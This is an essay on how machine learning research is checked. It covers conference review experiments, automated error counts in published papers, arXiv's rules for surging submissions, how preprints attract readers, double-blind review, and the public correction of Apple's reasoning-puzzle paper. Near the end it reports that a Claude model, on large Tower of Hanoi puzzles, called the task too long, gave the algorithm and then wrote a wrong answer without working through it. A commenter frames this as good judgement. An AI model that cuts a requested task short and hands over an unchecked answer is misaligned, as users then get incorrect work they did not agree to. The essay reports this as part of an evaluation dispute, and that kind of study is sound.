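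A fatal flaw therefore decided the outcome in 2% of the splits and was at issue in 3%. In the other 97%, one committee wanted to reject the paper but had not found an error that would have kept it out under this rule. The chairs did not believe that accepting 92 extra papers because of the experiment had meaningfully lowered the quality of the conference.

The share of disagreements that concern correctness is probably higher than 2%. The rule left out errors that authors could easily fix, and probably also the common complaint that the experiments are too thin to support the claims. The committees didn't know about the experiment, so nobody had asked those rejecting a paper to look for a fatal flaw. The area chairs' later comments on the split papers mentioned some errors that only one committee had noticed, though Beygelzimer and colleagues don't give a count. But about half of the chairs'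 answers described borderline papers, and many of the rest concerned the value of the contribution, so correctness probably caused well under half of the splits.

The four rejections also say nothing about flaws that both committees overlooked. A rough calculation shows how many there might be. Suppose that each committee has a 24% chance of noticing a fatal flaw in a paper it would otherwise accept, which is the high estimate from Shah's test. For every flawed paper that exactly one committee catches, the number that both miss is

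0.76² / (2 × 0.24 × 0.76) = 1.6

Four visible cases would then imply about six hidden ones among the 99 papers that both committees accepted. If committees noticed half of all fatal flaws, the number of hidden cases would be only two. These numbers are illustrative because the calculation assumes that all flaws are equally easy to notice and that both committees would otherwise have accepted all the flawed papers.

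Review worked as intended for the four papers, since one committee found an error that the other had missed. In one case, the committee that missed the error had selected the paper for special attention. In an ordinary year, each paper would have had only one committee, and whether it caught the error would have depended on which reviewers the paper got.

### Mistakes in published papers

Finding errors that no committee reported requires rereading the published papers. *To Err Is Human* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) did this with OpenAI's language model GPT-5 for 2,500 randomly chosen papers from ICLR, NeurIPS and the journal TMLR. The researchers told the model to look for objective mistakes, such as wrong formulas, miscalculated table entries and claims that contradict the reported results, and to ignore originality, writing quality and the choice of experiments. In a second step,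 the model rechecked each suspected mistake, discarded false alarms and marked the mistakes that might be substantive.

The checker flagged an average of 4.7 mistakes per paper and at least one in 99.2% of the papers. Of these mistakes, 54% were in mathematics or formulas and 31% were in the text. The rest were in tables, figures or cross-references, such as a pointer to the wrong equation.

| | ICLR | NeurIPS | TMLR |
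|---|---|---|---|
| Papers checked | 1,600 | 500 | 400 |
| Years | 2018–2025 | 2021–2025 | 2022–2025 |
| Flags per paper, all years | 4.5 | 4.7 | 5.3 |
| Flags per paper, start of period | 4.1 | 3.8 | 5.0 |
| Flags per paper, 2025 | 5.2 | 5.9 | 5.5 |
| Papers with a possibly substantive mistake | 23.8% | 30.8% | 36.0% |

Bianchi and colleagues examined all 316 of the checker's flags in a sample of 60 papers and confirmed that 263 were real mistakes, a precision of 83.2%. To measure recall, the share of real mistakes that the checker finds, they planted 90 mistakes in copies of five of their own papers. It found 60% of them, doing best on formulas (67%) and worst on cross-references (54%).

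These two figures allow a rough correction of the count. Multiplying by the precision removes false alarms, and dividing by the recall adds back the mistakes that the checker missed:

4.66 × 0.832 / 0.60 = 6.5

A typical published paper may therefore contain six or seven objective mistakes, but the true number could be quite different. The 60 papers in the precision test were not typical, since each had at least one possibly substantive flag, and real mistakes may be harder or easier to find than planted ones. Recall also depends heavily on the errors chosen. GPT-5 located 39% of the errors that Xi and colleagues planted, while the best AI system in Litvak's *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) caught 71 of 100 errors in psychology papers.

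### Slips and serious mistakes

Most of the mistakes are minor. A wrong cross-reference delays the reader by a minute, and a typo in a formula may do no harm if the rest of the derivation uses the correct version. The model could generate a correct fix for about three quarters of the mistakes it identified.

The share of papers with a possibly substantive mistake matters more, and it ranges from 24% at ICLR to 36% at TMLR. Bianchi and colleagues define such a mistake as one that could change some of a paper's results, alter their interpretation or confuse a typical reader in a way that isn't obvious. This definition is much broader than the NeurIPS idea of a fatal flaw.

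An ICLR 2018 paper on word representations described a dataset as having 30 million pairs and reported using the first 15 million. The dataset has only about 0.3 million pairs. The error would mislead anyone trying to repeat the work, but the results could still be right.

The second example is a theorem from ICLR 2021 about a method that computes a numerical summary of a graph, meaning a set of points joined by arrows. The theorem states conditions under which two different graphs never get the same summary. Its proof starts from two graphs with equal summaries and concludes that the points with no outgoing arrows must be identical in both graphs and carry identical values. But the summary pools the values without recording which point each came from, so equal summaries only show that the two pools match. The proof therefore doesn't establish the theorem, though the theorem might still be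 true.

The human checkers did not always agree with the model's ratings of which mistakes were substantive. Of the 263 confirmed mistakes, the model marked 76 as substantive and the checkers marked 86, with 62 in common. The checkers rated about a fifth of the model's substantive cases as minor, and rated 24 mistakes as substantive that the model had not. The percentages for each venue are best treated as rough estimates, something like a quarter to a third of papers.

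The comparison that makes TMLR's 36% look bad is uneven, because the ICLR sample goes back to 2018, when the checker found fewer mistakes per paper. In 2025, TMLR's 5.5 mistakes per paper fell between the figures for the two conferences. Its difference from NeurIPS could easily be chance, since each of those figures rests on about 100 papers and has a standard error of roughly 0.2. Still, there is no sign here that TMLR removes more of these small mistakes by making correctness its main standard and asking reviewers to concentrate on whether the evidence supports the claims.

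None of these figures measures how often reviewers miss errors. Some mistakes were in appendices that reviewers didn't have to read. Authors may have introduced others while preparing the final version, after review. A reviewer may also have spotted a wrong symbol and thought it too trivial to mention, or mentioned it to authors who never corrected it.

### Why a rising count need not mean worse review

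The number of mistakes per NeurIPS paper rose from 3.8 in 2021 to 5.9 in 2025, a 55% increase. With about 100 papers from each year, this increase is much too large to be chance. ICLR's count rose by 27% over seven years. The data fit several explanations, including overworked reviewers.

In 2024, NeurIPS began requiring authors to put appendices in the same file as the paper, so later files contained more text and had more room for mistakes. To test whether this explained the increase, Bianchi and colleagues gave the checker only the first ten pages of each NeurIPS paper. The number of mistakes and the share of papers with a possibly substantive mistake still rose, so the added appendices cannot be the whole explanation.

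Authors may also be making more mistakes. The number of mistakes in a published paper depends on how many it had at the start as well as on how many were corrected during review. If review led authors to correct a quarter of their mistakes, papers that began with 5.1 mistakes would be published with 3.8, and papers that began with 7.9 would be published with 5.9. Reviewers would have been equally effective in both years, and would have prompted more corrections per paper in the second. Bianchi and colleagues point out that researchers often assemble papers quickly to meet competitive deadlines.

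Part of the trend may come from the checker. GPT-5 could be better at finding mistakes in recent kinds of work, or more likely to report false ones in it. The precision test combined papers from different years, so its overall result can't rule this out.

Direct evidence that reviewing has become worse is weak. Kuznetsov and colleagues describe the evidence on both sides as largely anecdotal. Qualified reviewers are scarce and busy, but conferences have refined their procedures, and each round of reviewing gives more people experience. Kuznetsov and colleagues also measured review texts and found no consistent decline, but their measurements did not cover whether reviewers found errors.

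A better test would be to run the same checker on papers before and after review. ICLR would be a good place to try it, since authors can revise their papers during the discussion. This would measure how many mistakes disappeared, but not whether reviewers or the authors found them.

### Invented citations

A reference to a paper that doesn't exist is among the easiest errors to verify, because anyone can search for the title. GPTZero, a company that sells software for detecting AI-generated text, checked 4,841 of the 5,290 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025. It found at least 100 invented citations in 51 of them, although at least three reviewers had evaluated each paper, as reported in The Decoder's *Over 100 fake citations slip through peer review at top AI conference*. Some of the citations had obvious signs of invention, such as an author called "John Doe".

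GPTZero has a commercial interest in finding such cases because publicity for them promotes its product. But people can check its main finding without trusting its software by looking up the listed references. About 1% of the papers it checked were affected, far below the 31% of NeurIPS papers in which Bianchi and colleagues' checker flagged a possibly substantive mistake.

An invented reference doesn't make a paper's results wrong. Most of these references probably come from careless use of a language model, not deliberate fabrication. They suggest that the authors had not read everything they cited, and they show that reviewers seldom look up references. It seems sensible for reviewers to leave this check to software, since the kind ICLR used in 2026 can check a whole list in moments.

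### What review corrects and what it stops

Review also improves papers, and some studies, mostly in biology and medicine, have tried to measure this by comparing earlier and later versions. In 1994 Steven Goodman and colleagues compared 111 manuscripts submitted to *Annals of Internal Medicine* with their published versions. The published versions were better on 33 of 34 aspects of reporting. The largest gains were in how authors discussed limitations, how far they generalised, how they used confidence intervals and how strongly they worded their conclusions.

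Comparisons with preprints show smaller effects. Clarissa Carneiro and colleagues (2020) scored how completely papers reported their methods and results. Journal versions included 4.7 percentage points more of the required items than preprints of the same papers on bioRxiv, biology's counterpart to arXiv. Liam Brierley and colleagues (2022) looked at preprints that journals had published by the end of April 2020. The abstract's conclusions had changed in a definite way for 17.2% of the COVID-19 preprints and 7.2% of the others, but most of these changes did not alter what the paper concluded.

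Review therefore most likely makes an accepted paper fuller and more cautious but leaves its findings much the same. This helps readers, especially those who would take an overstated conclusion at face value. It is less clear why the findings change so little. They may mostly have been right to begin with, or the reviewers may have missed what was wrong with them. The planted-error tests suggest that reviewers missed errors in at least some cases.

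These results may not apply to machine learning. Medical journals employ editors and often take a paper through several rounds of revision, while NeurIPS authors cannot submit a revised paper before the decision. A conference can still require changes, as NeurIPS did in 2021 when its committees set conditions that the two disputed papers had to meet before they could appear. At ICLR, a comparison of paper versions would have to separate corrected errors from the extra experiments and references that reviewers often request.

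Comparing preprints with published papers also misses much of what review does, because it includes only papers that a journal or conference eventually accepted. For example, ten of 100 preprints submitted to a journal might have a wrong central result. If reviewers notice eight of the ten and the journal rejects those for good, it publishes the other two, still wrong, along with the 90 sound papers. A researcher who compares the 92 published papers with their preprints will find no corrected conclusions and may decide that review achieved nothing, although it kept eight of the ten wrong papers out of the journal.

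Bianchi and colleagues' count of mistakes and GPTZero's search for invented citations also leave out the errors that review stopped, because both examined only accepted papers. Counting those errors would mean checking the objections in reviews of rejected papers, since reviewers can be wrong. ICLR's public archive makes this possible, but it would take a lot of expert time.

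## Which preprints get read

People can still read a paper that a conference has rejected, because its authors can post it on arXiv or leave it there. arXiv's moderators check each paper lightly before it appears, and after that, whether it gets read depends on whether anyone notices it.

### What arXiv checks before posting

To post on arXiv in a field for the first time, an author needs an endorsement from an established arXiv author, who vouches that the newcomer belongs there. Until January 2026, an email address at a university or research institute could serve instead.

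Endorsers must have posted a certain number of papers in the field within the past five years. They should know the newcomer or look at the paper, but arXiv doesn't expect them to read it in detail or check that it is correct.

Volunteer moderators, who hold advanced degrees in their subjects, then look at each submission. They check that it is in the right category, has proper sections, figures and references, and contains original research. Course projects and research proposals usually fail these checks. arXiv's rules also let moderators decline a paper that lacks originality or significance, or that needs major revision, as a conference reviewer might. But moderators apply a much lower standard, give no feedback, and are not expected to check whether a proof holds or an experiment supports its conclusion.

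Once arXiv announces a paper, the paper stays on the record permanently, though arXiv can mark it as withdrawn if it turns out to break the rules.

### New rules for a flood of papers

arXiv received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026, according to Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*. Monthly submissions took eight years to double and then doubled again in two. The September 2026 papers also produced almost 9,000 support tickets, more than one for every five submissions. Growth was fastest in arXiv's artificial intelligence category, where submissions rose more than sixfold in two years, as 闻乐 (2026) reported for the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI.

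Much of the growth comes from AI tools that make papers quicker to write. arXiv lets authors use these tools if they disclose it and take responsibility for the result. It objects to the thin papers, single studies cut into several articles, and dense AI-written text that many of them submit.

arXiv's computer science section acted first against survey articles, which summarise existing research, and position papers, which argue for a view. *Attention Authors* (2025), an arXiv notice of 31 October, requires that a journal or conference peer review and accept such a paper before its authors submit it to arXiv. They must supply proof of acceptance, and The Decoder reported that arXiv will probably reject the paper without it. Ordinary research papers are exempt. Since early 2026 arXiv has also required a full English version of every paper. This rule affects few authors, since only about 1%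 of submissions are not in English, according to Physics Today.

In May 2026 arXiv clarified that authors face a one-year ban if a paper contains "incontrovertible evidence" that they didn't check what a language model wrote for them. The examples that 404 Media quotes include invented references and a leftover instruction from the model to fill in real numbers from the experiments. Software looks for suspect papers and readers can report others, according to CERN Courier (2026). After the ban, arXiv may ask the author to submit only peer-reviewed work, typically until three such papers have gone through. Research integrity experts welcomed the penalty but doubted that arXiv could enforce it at scale, according to Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026).

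Since 1 October 2026, arXiv has limited each person to two new submissions a month and three in progress at a time. Papers that moderators decline count toward the monthly limit. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, told Gault (2026) that a fairly small group of authors took up a disproportionate amount of moderators' time, which could delay other people's papers by days or weeks. The cap applies to the person who uploads a paper, so the astrophysics blogger telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to get round it by taking turns uploading.

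Submissions still rose to a record 42,152 in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). That is 4.4% more than in September, but October is a day longer and submissions had already been growing by almost 3% a month. One month of data can't show whether the cap works. The cap may mainly stop a few extreme cases, because most authors never post three papers in a month.

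arXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, told CERN Courier that rejection rates have climbed and that the number of papers held back for a closer look has climbed faster, but gave no figures.

These rules target volume and carelessness. An author can lose access to arXiv for a year over an invented reference, but a false theorem with genuine references breaks no rule. Conference reviewers seldom look up references, and some NeurIPS 2025 papers contained invented citations. Authors who posted one of those papers unchanged on arXiv would now risk a ban.

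arXiv also increasingly relies on peer review to settle its difficult cases. It does so for surveys and for some authors returning from a ban, and it may require a journal acceptance before it hears an appeal. A good survey by someone outside the usual networks therefore has to wait months for a committee, even if arXiv would have posted it within days in 2024.

### How unevenly readers spread their attention

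October's submissions came to about 1,900 per working day across all fields. At one minute per abstract, reading a day's submissions would take 32 hours, and reading a tenth of them would take more than three. Researchers therefore rely on others to select papers. Some follow accounts on X that post links to a few new papers a day, while others use newsletters or Hugging Face's Daily Papers page, where users vote for papers they like. AI companies announce their own work to large audiences, and Google Scholar can alert readers when a researcher they follow posts a new paper.

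arXiv doesn't publish download counts for individual papers, only totals. *Monthly Downloads* gives about 3.37 billion downloads up to August 2025, and *Monthly Submissions* counts 2.98 million papers up to March 2026. Dividing one by the other gives an average of roughly 1,100 downloads per paper. This says little about a typical new preprint, because the total covers 34 years, includes some automated traffic that arXiv could not filter out, and could come largely from a small number of famous papers.

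Citations are easier to compare. Su and colleagues followed 1,527 ICML 2023 papers for 16 months. The median paper had fewer than five citations, while 22 papers had more than 150. If the logarithm of citations follows a bell curve fitted to those two figures, the most cited tenth of the papers would have received around 60% of all the citations, and the less cited half about 5%. The same curve gives an average of 16 citations, which is plausible given the averages in the study. Authors considered all of these papers good enough to submit to a leading conference, so attention is probably even more uneven across all of arXiv.

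*To ArXiv or not to ArXiv* (Rastogi, Stelmakh and colleagues, 2022) reports a survey that comes closer to measuring who sees a preprint. The survey asked reviewers at two 2021 conferences, ICML and EC (on economics and computation), whether they had seen certain preprints outside their reviewing duties. At ICML, reviewers had seen about 11% of the preprints from the ten top-ranked institutions and 7% of the others. At EC, a much smaller conference, the figures were 22% and 18%.

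Rastogi and colleagues correctly describe the link between an institution's rank and its preprints' visibility as weak, with correlations of 0.06 and 0.05, but correlations tend to be small when very few people have seen any given paper. ICML reviewers were more than one and a half times as likely to have seen a preprint if it came from a top institution, though most had not seen it.

### Whether promotion brings citations

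Publicised papers receive more citations, but people tend to publicise papers that look important, so this correlation alone can't show that publicity increases citations.

*Citation Count Analysis for Papers with Preprints* (Feldman, Lo and Ammar, 2018) compared papers at leading computer science conferences that were posted on arXiv before acceptance with papers posted afterwards. The early ones had 65% more citations in the following year, after adjusting for the authors' citation records, the venue and time online. Feldman and colleagues say this finding is not causal. Authors may be quicker to post the papers they are proudest of.

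Weissburg, Arora and colleagues (2024), in *AI/ML Influencers Have a Place in the Academic Process*, studied more than 8,000 papers shared by two popular X accounts, run by AK and Aran Komatsuzaki. They matched each paper on nine characteristics with one that neither account had shared. The median citation count of the shared papers was two to three times that of the matched papers. Matching controls for recorded differences between papers, but not for whatever else led AK or Komatsuzaki to choose one paper over another. If they are good judges of papers, the ones they chose would collect more citations even if nobody followed their accounts.

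Physics provides better evidence of cause. arXiv's daily announcements list papers in the order they arrived, and some authors time their submissions to come first. *Positional Effects on Citation and Readership in arXiv* (Haque and Ginsparg, 2009) separated those authors from others who seemed to have reached the top by chance. Astrophysics papers in first place had a median of 83% more citations than papers lower down. For those that got there by chance, the advantage was still 44%. A paper's position on the list on one day seems to have affected its citations for years.

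Experiments that choose papers at random give the cleanest test of whether tweeting about a paper raises its citations, but their results conflict. In *Does Tweeting Improve Citations?* (2021), Luc, Archer and colleagues randomly assigned 112 articles on heart and chest surgery to be tweeted or not. A year later, the tweeted articles had gained 3.1 citations on average and the others 0.7. In *Controlled Experiment Finds No Detectable Citation Bump from Twitter Promotion* (2024), Branch, Côté and colleagues reported a larger trial in the life sciences. Eleven scientists with large followings tweeted 110 randomly chosen articles, which were compared with 440 untweeted articles from the same journals and months. Downloads of the tweeted articles immediately rose to between 2.6 and 3.9 times those of the others. After three years, however, the tweeted articles had only 7% to 12% more citations,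 a difference that could be due to chance.

The larger trial deserves more weight, and it suggests that many people who open a paper because of a post never use it in their own work. It doesn't settle the question for machine learning, because its articles were already published in journals and researchers in the field had other ways of finding them. An unreviewed preprint from an unknown group may have no other way of reaching readers. No one seems to have run a randomised trial with machine learning preprints, so the two- to threefold difference that Weissburg and colleagues found is best treated as an upper limit on those accounts' effect.

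### Famous names

Looking at the author's name is a quick way to decide what to read. Simcoe and Waguespack (2011), in *Status, Quality, and Attention*, tested the effect of authors' names at the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes technical standards for the internet. Anyone can send it a proposal, and it announces new ones by email. For a time, when there were unusually many proposals, the emails replaced some authors' names with "et al." and left others visible.

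Proposals by well-known authors normally succeeded more often than those by unknown authors, and name recognition explained up to three quarters of the gap. This effect disappeared for proposals that had already passed a first screening and received closer scrutiny.

The setting resembles arXiv in that far more documents arrive than anyone can read. The result suggests that fame matters most when readers choose what to open, and less once they are reading carefully. It also suggests that authors' names will matter more as submissions increase. If so, the large number of AI-written papers probably hurts unknown authors both by making their work harder to find and by giving readers a reason to trust only people they have heard of.

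### How the two filters go wrong

A conference assigns about three or four readers to each submission that reaches review, regardless of who wrote it. On arXiv, a few preprints get thousands of readers and many get almost none. A committee can reject a good paper, but someone has at least looked at it and written down a reason. When readers overlook a good preprint, there is no decision to appeal and usually no sign that anything went wrong.

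Public attention may depend on chance as much as review does. Nobody can rerun arXiv to test this, but Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) ran a similar experiment with music in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*. They offered 48 unknown songs to more than 14,000 people on a website. Some participants saw only the songs. The rest were divided among eight separate copies of the site, where they also saw how often earlier visitors to the same copy had downloaded each song.

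Showing the counts made popular songs more popular and made it harder to predict which songs would succeed. The best songs, judged by the choices of people who saw no counts, rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but the others could rank almost anywhere. One song of middling quality came first in one copy and fortieth in another.

This looks a lot like the "messy middle" at NeurIPS, where two committees agree on the hopeless papers and disagree on many of the rest, but it has a different cause. Reviewers start by forming their own opinions, so adding more of them makes the average more reliable. Readers who follow votes and view counts copy one another, so a large audience may reflect much less independent judgement than its size suggests. For example, a thousand people might read a preprint only because one account with many followers posted it.

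Researchers choosing papers probably depend less on popularity than this comparison implies. Many need a method that works, and they drop one that doesn't. This corrects misplaced attention, provided somebody tries the method, and a committee has no similar way to correct its decisions. Readers can also adopt papers that conferences rejected, and some of these, such as "Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network", became influential.

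### Who gains from posting early

Speed is the most obvious benefit of a preprint, since arXiv normally takes days and a conference takes months. The arXiv date also protects authors if a rival group posts the same idea while the paper is under review.

Authors whose papers were rejected gain even more. Rejection delays recognition, but people can still use the work while the authors resubmit it. A doctoral student can list a preprint on a job application, and an employer can read it.

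Authors without a following gain less from posting a preprint. They get the date and the link but few readers, and since January 2026 some of them also have to find an endorser. A student in a large laboratory can ask a supervisor, but someone working alone, or at a university where nobody else posts on arXiv, has to write to strangers. arXiv discourages emailing many potential endorsers at once.

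Careful but unexciting preprints also get few readers. A replication that confirms a known result, or experiments showing that a popular trick adds nothing, rarely make a good post on X. A conference committee that values novelty may also reject such a paper, but its reviewers still have to read it. The journal TMLR doesn't require novelty, so it suits this kind of work better than a selective conference or open preprint discussion.

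Posting too early can also harm an author. A weak first version stays on arXiv under the author's name even after the author posts a better one, and readers who saw the first version may not come back.

### How names get back into blind review

Double-blind review exists because reviewers treat famous authors differently. Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin (2017) describe the best-known test in computer science in *Reviewer Bias in Single- versus Double-blind Peer Review*. It took place at WSDM 2017, a web search and data mining conference that accepted 15.6% of its submissions. Each paper had four reviewers, only two of whom saw the authors' names and affiliations.

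Reviewers who could see authors' names bid to review 22% fewer papers than reviewers who couldn't, and they favoured papers from top universities and companies. They were then more likely to recommend accepting papers by certain groups of authors, even after Tomkins and colleagues adjusted for the scores from reviewers who couldn't see the names.

Tomkins and colleagues reported the effect as a change in odds, which are the chance of a positive recommendation divided by the chance of a negative one. The table converts these figures to probabilities for a paper that would otherwise have a 25% chance of a positive recommendation from each reviewer.

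| What the reviewer can see | Odds multiplied by | Chance of a positive recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the authors | 1.00 | 25% |
| A famous author | 1.63 | 35% |
| A top university | 1.58 | 34% |
| A top company | 2.10 | 41% |

These figures may be too high. Stelmakh, Shah and Singh (2019), in *On Testing for Biases in Peer Review*, showed that a test of this kind can indicate bias where none exists, partly because the blind reviewers' scores are a noisy measure of a paper's quality. If famous authors do write better papers, the noisy scores capture only part of their advantage, and the analysis may attribute the rest to their names. Reviewers also bid on papers, so the two groups did not get theirs purely at random.

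An experiment in finance avoids this objection by using a single paper. For *Nobel and Novice*, Huber, Inoua and colleagues (2022) invited more than 3,300 researchers to review a manuscript written by a Nobel laureate and a little-known junior colleague. Of the reviewers who saw only the laureate's name, 23% recommended rejection, compared with 48% of those who saw no name and 65% of those who saw only the junior author's name. Since the text was identical, quality can't explain the gap. The experiment is good evidence that names can change a reviewer's verdict, although one manuscript with a Nobel laureate is an extreme case.

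A preprint can undo the anonymity of double-blind review. *To ArXiv or not to ArXiv* reports that more than a third of the reviewers who answered its survey said they had searched online for a paper they were assigned. The true share may be higher, since some reviewers will not admit to searching even anonymously. If a third of reviewers search and do so independently, a paper with three reviewers has a 70% chance that at least one of them looks for it. When the paper is on arXiv, the search will usually reveal who wrote it.

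Without a preprint, double-blind review hides authors' identities fairly well. In *Effectiveness of Anonymization in Double-Blind Review*, Le Goues, Brun and colleagues (2018) asked reviewers at three software conferences to guess who wrote the papers they reviewed. Between 74% and 90% of the reviews contained no correct guess. At those conferences, at least, the common argument that reviewers in a small field know who wrote everything is mostly wrong.

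The effect on decisions is harder to measure. Elazar, Zhang and colleagues (2023) studied it in *Estimating the Causal Effect of Early ArXiving on Paper Acceptance*, using ICLR submissions from 2018 to 2022. Papers posted before review may be better to start with, so the researchers used later citations to estimate and remove that advantage. After this adjustment, early posting increased the chance of acceptance slightly at most, and the effect did not differ significantly between much-cited and less-cited authors, or between higher- and lower-ranked institutions.

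The correction works only if posting early doesn't attract citations. If it does, as Feldman and colleagues' figures may suggest, the method subtracts too much and underestimates the effect on acceptance.

The average effect is small, but reviewers who see the names may still be biased. If a famous author's name raises a reviewer's chance of recommending a paper from 25% to 35%, as the WSDM figures imply, and one reviewer in three finds the preprint, the average chance rises by only about three percentage points. That would be hard to detect in records as noisy as ICLR's, but it could still determine whether some papers near the cutoff are accepted.

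### Arguments over embargoes

Some conferences have tried to protect anonymity with an embargo, a period during which authors may not post a version of their paper with their names on it. The most prominent example came from the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), which runs the main conferences on language research. Starting in 2018, its embargo ran from one month before the submission deadline until the decision. Authors could still submit a paper they had posted before the embargo began.

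The case for an embargo is that reviewers can't find a preprint that hasn't been posted. Telling reviewers not to search, as NeurIPS does, relies on their self-control and doesn't stop a paper from turning up in their social media feed. An embargo also protects the people with the most to lose from being identified. If the finance experiment is any guide, these are unknown authors, whose papers do better when reviewers don't see their names.

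ACL's version had a gap, because a group that finished a paper five weeks before the deadline could post it, promote it and submit it. Authors who finished in the last month, as many do, had to wait for the decision before posting. If reviewing took two or three months, they could lose three or four months in a fast-moving field, and longer if the paper was rejected and resubmitted. Large, well-organised laboratories could plan around the window more easily than a student working alone. The rule may have held back some of the people it was meant to protect, while leaving many famous authors identifiable.

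In January 2024 ACL dropped the embargo after a review by a committee it had set up. Authors must still leave their names off the submission, but they may post and discuss a preprint at any time. The main argument for the change was that delay clearly harmed authors, particularly those early in their careers, while the benefit to anonymity was uncertain. The ICLR study weakly supports the claim that the benefit was uncertain, because early posting made little measurable difference at a conference with no embargo. It can't show what a stricter embargo with no gap would have achieved.

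Other rules restrict publicity but allow preprints. In 2022, CVPR, the leading computer vision conference, let authors post submissions on arXiv but barred them from promoting the papers on social media during review. This should make reviewers less likely to discover authors' identities by accident, while letting authors keep their arXiv date. Reviewers can still search for a title, and it is hard to stop a stranger with a large following from sharing the paper.

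Anonymous preprints would avoid more of these problems. arXiv requires authors' names, but ICLR already shows every submission publicly without them, and ACL Rolling Review lets authors post an anonymous version on OpenReview. Readers can use the work at once, and there is a dated record for any later dispute over priority. Authors give up some immediate credit, and a student applying for jobs may not be able to wait for it. An anonymous preprint also has to attract readers without a well-known name or a laboratory's announcement, so famous groups have little reason to post anonymously unless a conference requires it.

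## How public discussion finds and corrects errors

Errors can remain in a preprint even when many people read it. For an error to be corrected, someone has to read the paper closely, have the code, data or proof needed to test the claim, and have a reason to speak up. That person has to post the criticism where others will see it, and then the authors or later researchers have to correct the record. A conference guarantees some of these steps for its submissions, but arXiv requires none of them.

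### Where corrections get lost

Most preprints get few readers, and those readers usually want to use the method or cite the result, so they may never look at the proof.

Readers who check a paper can't always test its claims. The security researcher Nicholas Carlini complained in 2020 that the InstaHide paper called its method for protecting training data private without defining what that meant, so no attack could count as breaking it. Other errors lie outside the paper. *Reviewing Scientific Papers for Critical Problems With Reasoning LLMs*, a 2025 study of withdrawn arXiv papers, set aside errors caused by bugs in the code, unreliable raw data or mistakes in work the paper relied on, which it treats as unlikely to be detectable from the manuscript alone.

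A reader who finds an error may decide that writing it up isn't worth the trouble. *Position* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) describes a researcher who noticed that a new optimiser (a method for adjusting a neural network during training) beat a standard one only because its inventors had tuned the standard one badly. The researcher said so on Twitter but never wrote it up, explaining that the field would not value such a publication.

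Public criticism can also be hard to find. Researchers have cited the paper on doc2vec, a method for representing documents as lists of numbers, nearly 14,000 times. Its second author, Tomas Mikolov, has said publicly that the first author's results were not reproducible, but a reader has to piece this together from comments scattered across the internet. Formal publication doesn't always help. A critique in the online journal Distill has 2% as many citations as the paper it criticizes.

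Finally, the authors may do nothing. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that the large machine learning conferences generally have no editorial board that can remove a flawed paper after acceptance and no procedure for attaching a correction. They acknowledge that some of their examples are anecdotes with two sides, and that peer-reviewed evidence on criticism after publication is scarce.

### How many readers it takes

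The main advantage of public discussion is the number of people who can take part. If each reader notices an error with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of n readers notices it is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The table uses two values of p. The first, 2%, is within the range suggested by Shah's test of conference reviewers. The second represents a much subtler error.

| Chance that each reader notices | No close readers | Three reviewers | 500 close readers |
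|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0% | 5.9% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 0% | 0.3% | 39% |

On these numbers, a popular preprint gets far better checking than any committee can provide, and an unread one gets none. But the formula overstates how well large crowds find errors, because readers don't notice errors independently.

Errors that are hard for everyone to notice limit what a crowd can find, just as they limit a committee. If half of all errors are impossible to notice and each reader has a 4% chance of noticing each of the others, three reviewers would find 5.8% of all errors, almost the same as before, but 500 readers would find only 50%.

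Readers also rely on one another to check the mathematics. If 480 of a preprint's 500 readers assume that somebody else has done it, only 20 read the paper closely, and the chance of finding the error falls to 33%. People are even less likely to check a proof if it comes from a famous group or if hundreds of papers already cite it.

Readers who notice an error may not report it. An assigned reviewer has to submit a review anyway, so adding a doubt takes little extra effort. If only one in ten ordinary readers who notice a problem posts about it, the effective value of p drops from 2% to 0.2%, and 500 readers have a 63% chance of exposing the error. Some readers will also post objections that are wrong. If 1% did so, 500 readers would produce five false alarms, and someone would have to sort them from the valid objections.

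### Apple's unsolvable puzzles

In early June 2025, researchers at Apple posted *The Illusion of Thinking*, which tested reasoning models on four kinds of puzzle that get harder as pieces are added. Reasoning models are language models that write out their working before they answer. Their accuracy fell to zero beyond a certain puzzle size. The researchers suggested that current approaches might be meeting fundamental barriers to general reasoning, and the paper drew a great deal of attention.

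In River Crossing, one of the puzzles, several actors and their agents must cross a river in a small boat. No actor may be near another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too. Apple's researchers tested models on versions with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three people. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) states that a boat for four or more people can get any number of pairs across, but a boat for three can get at most five across. The versions with six or more pairs therefore had no solution, and the researchers had counted every model as failing them.

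Readers found this error within about a week. *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a short comment dated 10 June, pointed out the impossible puzzles. The next day Lawrence Chan, of the AI evaluation group METR, made the same point in *beware general claims about generalizable reasoning*, a post on the Alignment Forum, where AI safety researchers discuss their work. Chan had reproduced some of the results and credited critics who had already raised problems on Twitter. The error was unusually easy to confirm without Apple's code or data, because the proof that no solution exists was already in the literature.

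The dispute over a second puzzle, the Tower of Hanoi, was less clear-cut. Moving N disks takes 2ᴺ − 1 moves. Lawsen estimated that each move takes ten tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), so 12 disks need about 41,000 tokens and 13 need about 82,000. A model limited to 64,000 tokens can't write out the answer for 13 disks, however well it reasons. But the models had begun to fail at seven or eight disks, where the answer is far shorter than that limit.

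Chan offered another explanation for the failures. With nine or more disks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet typically wrote that the task was too long to do by hand, gave the correct algorithm, and then wrote a wrong answer without working through the steps. Chan thought this showed good judgement about a tedious job. This explanation only partly accounts for the failures at seven and eight disks.

The first version of Lawsen's comment seemed to explain those failures too. It assumed that a model rewrites the whole list of moves at every step, which would use up the tokens at six or seven disks, very close to where the models failed. Other readers objected that models don't do this. Lawsen corrected the calculation, which moved the limit to 12 or 13 disks, but kept the conclusion. Chan later called the comment "quite sloppy" as well, noting that it misstated how hard two of the puzzles are.

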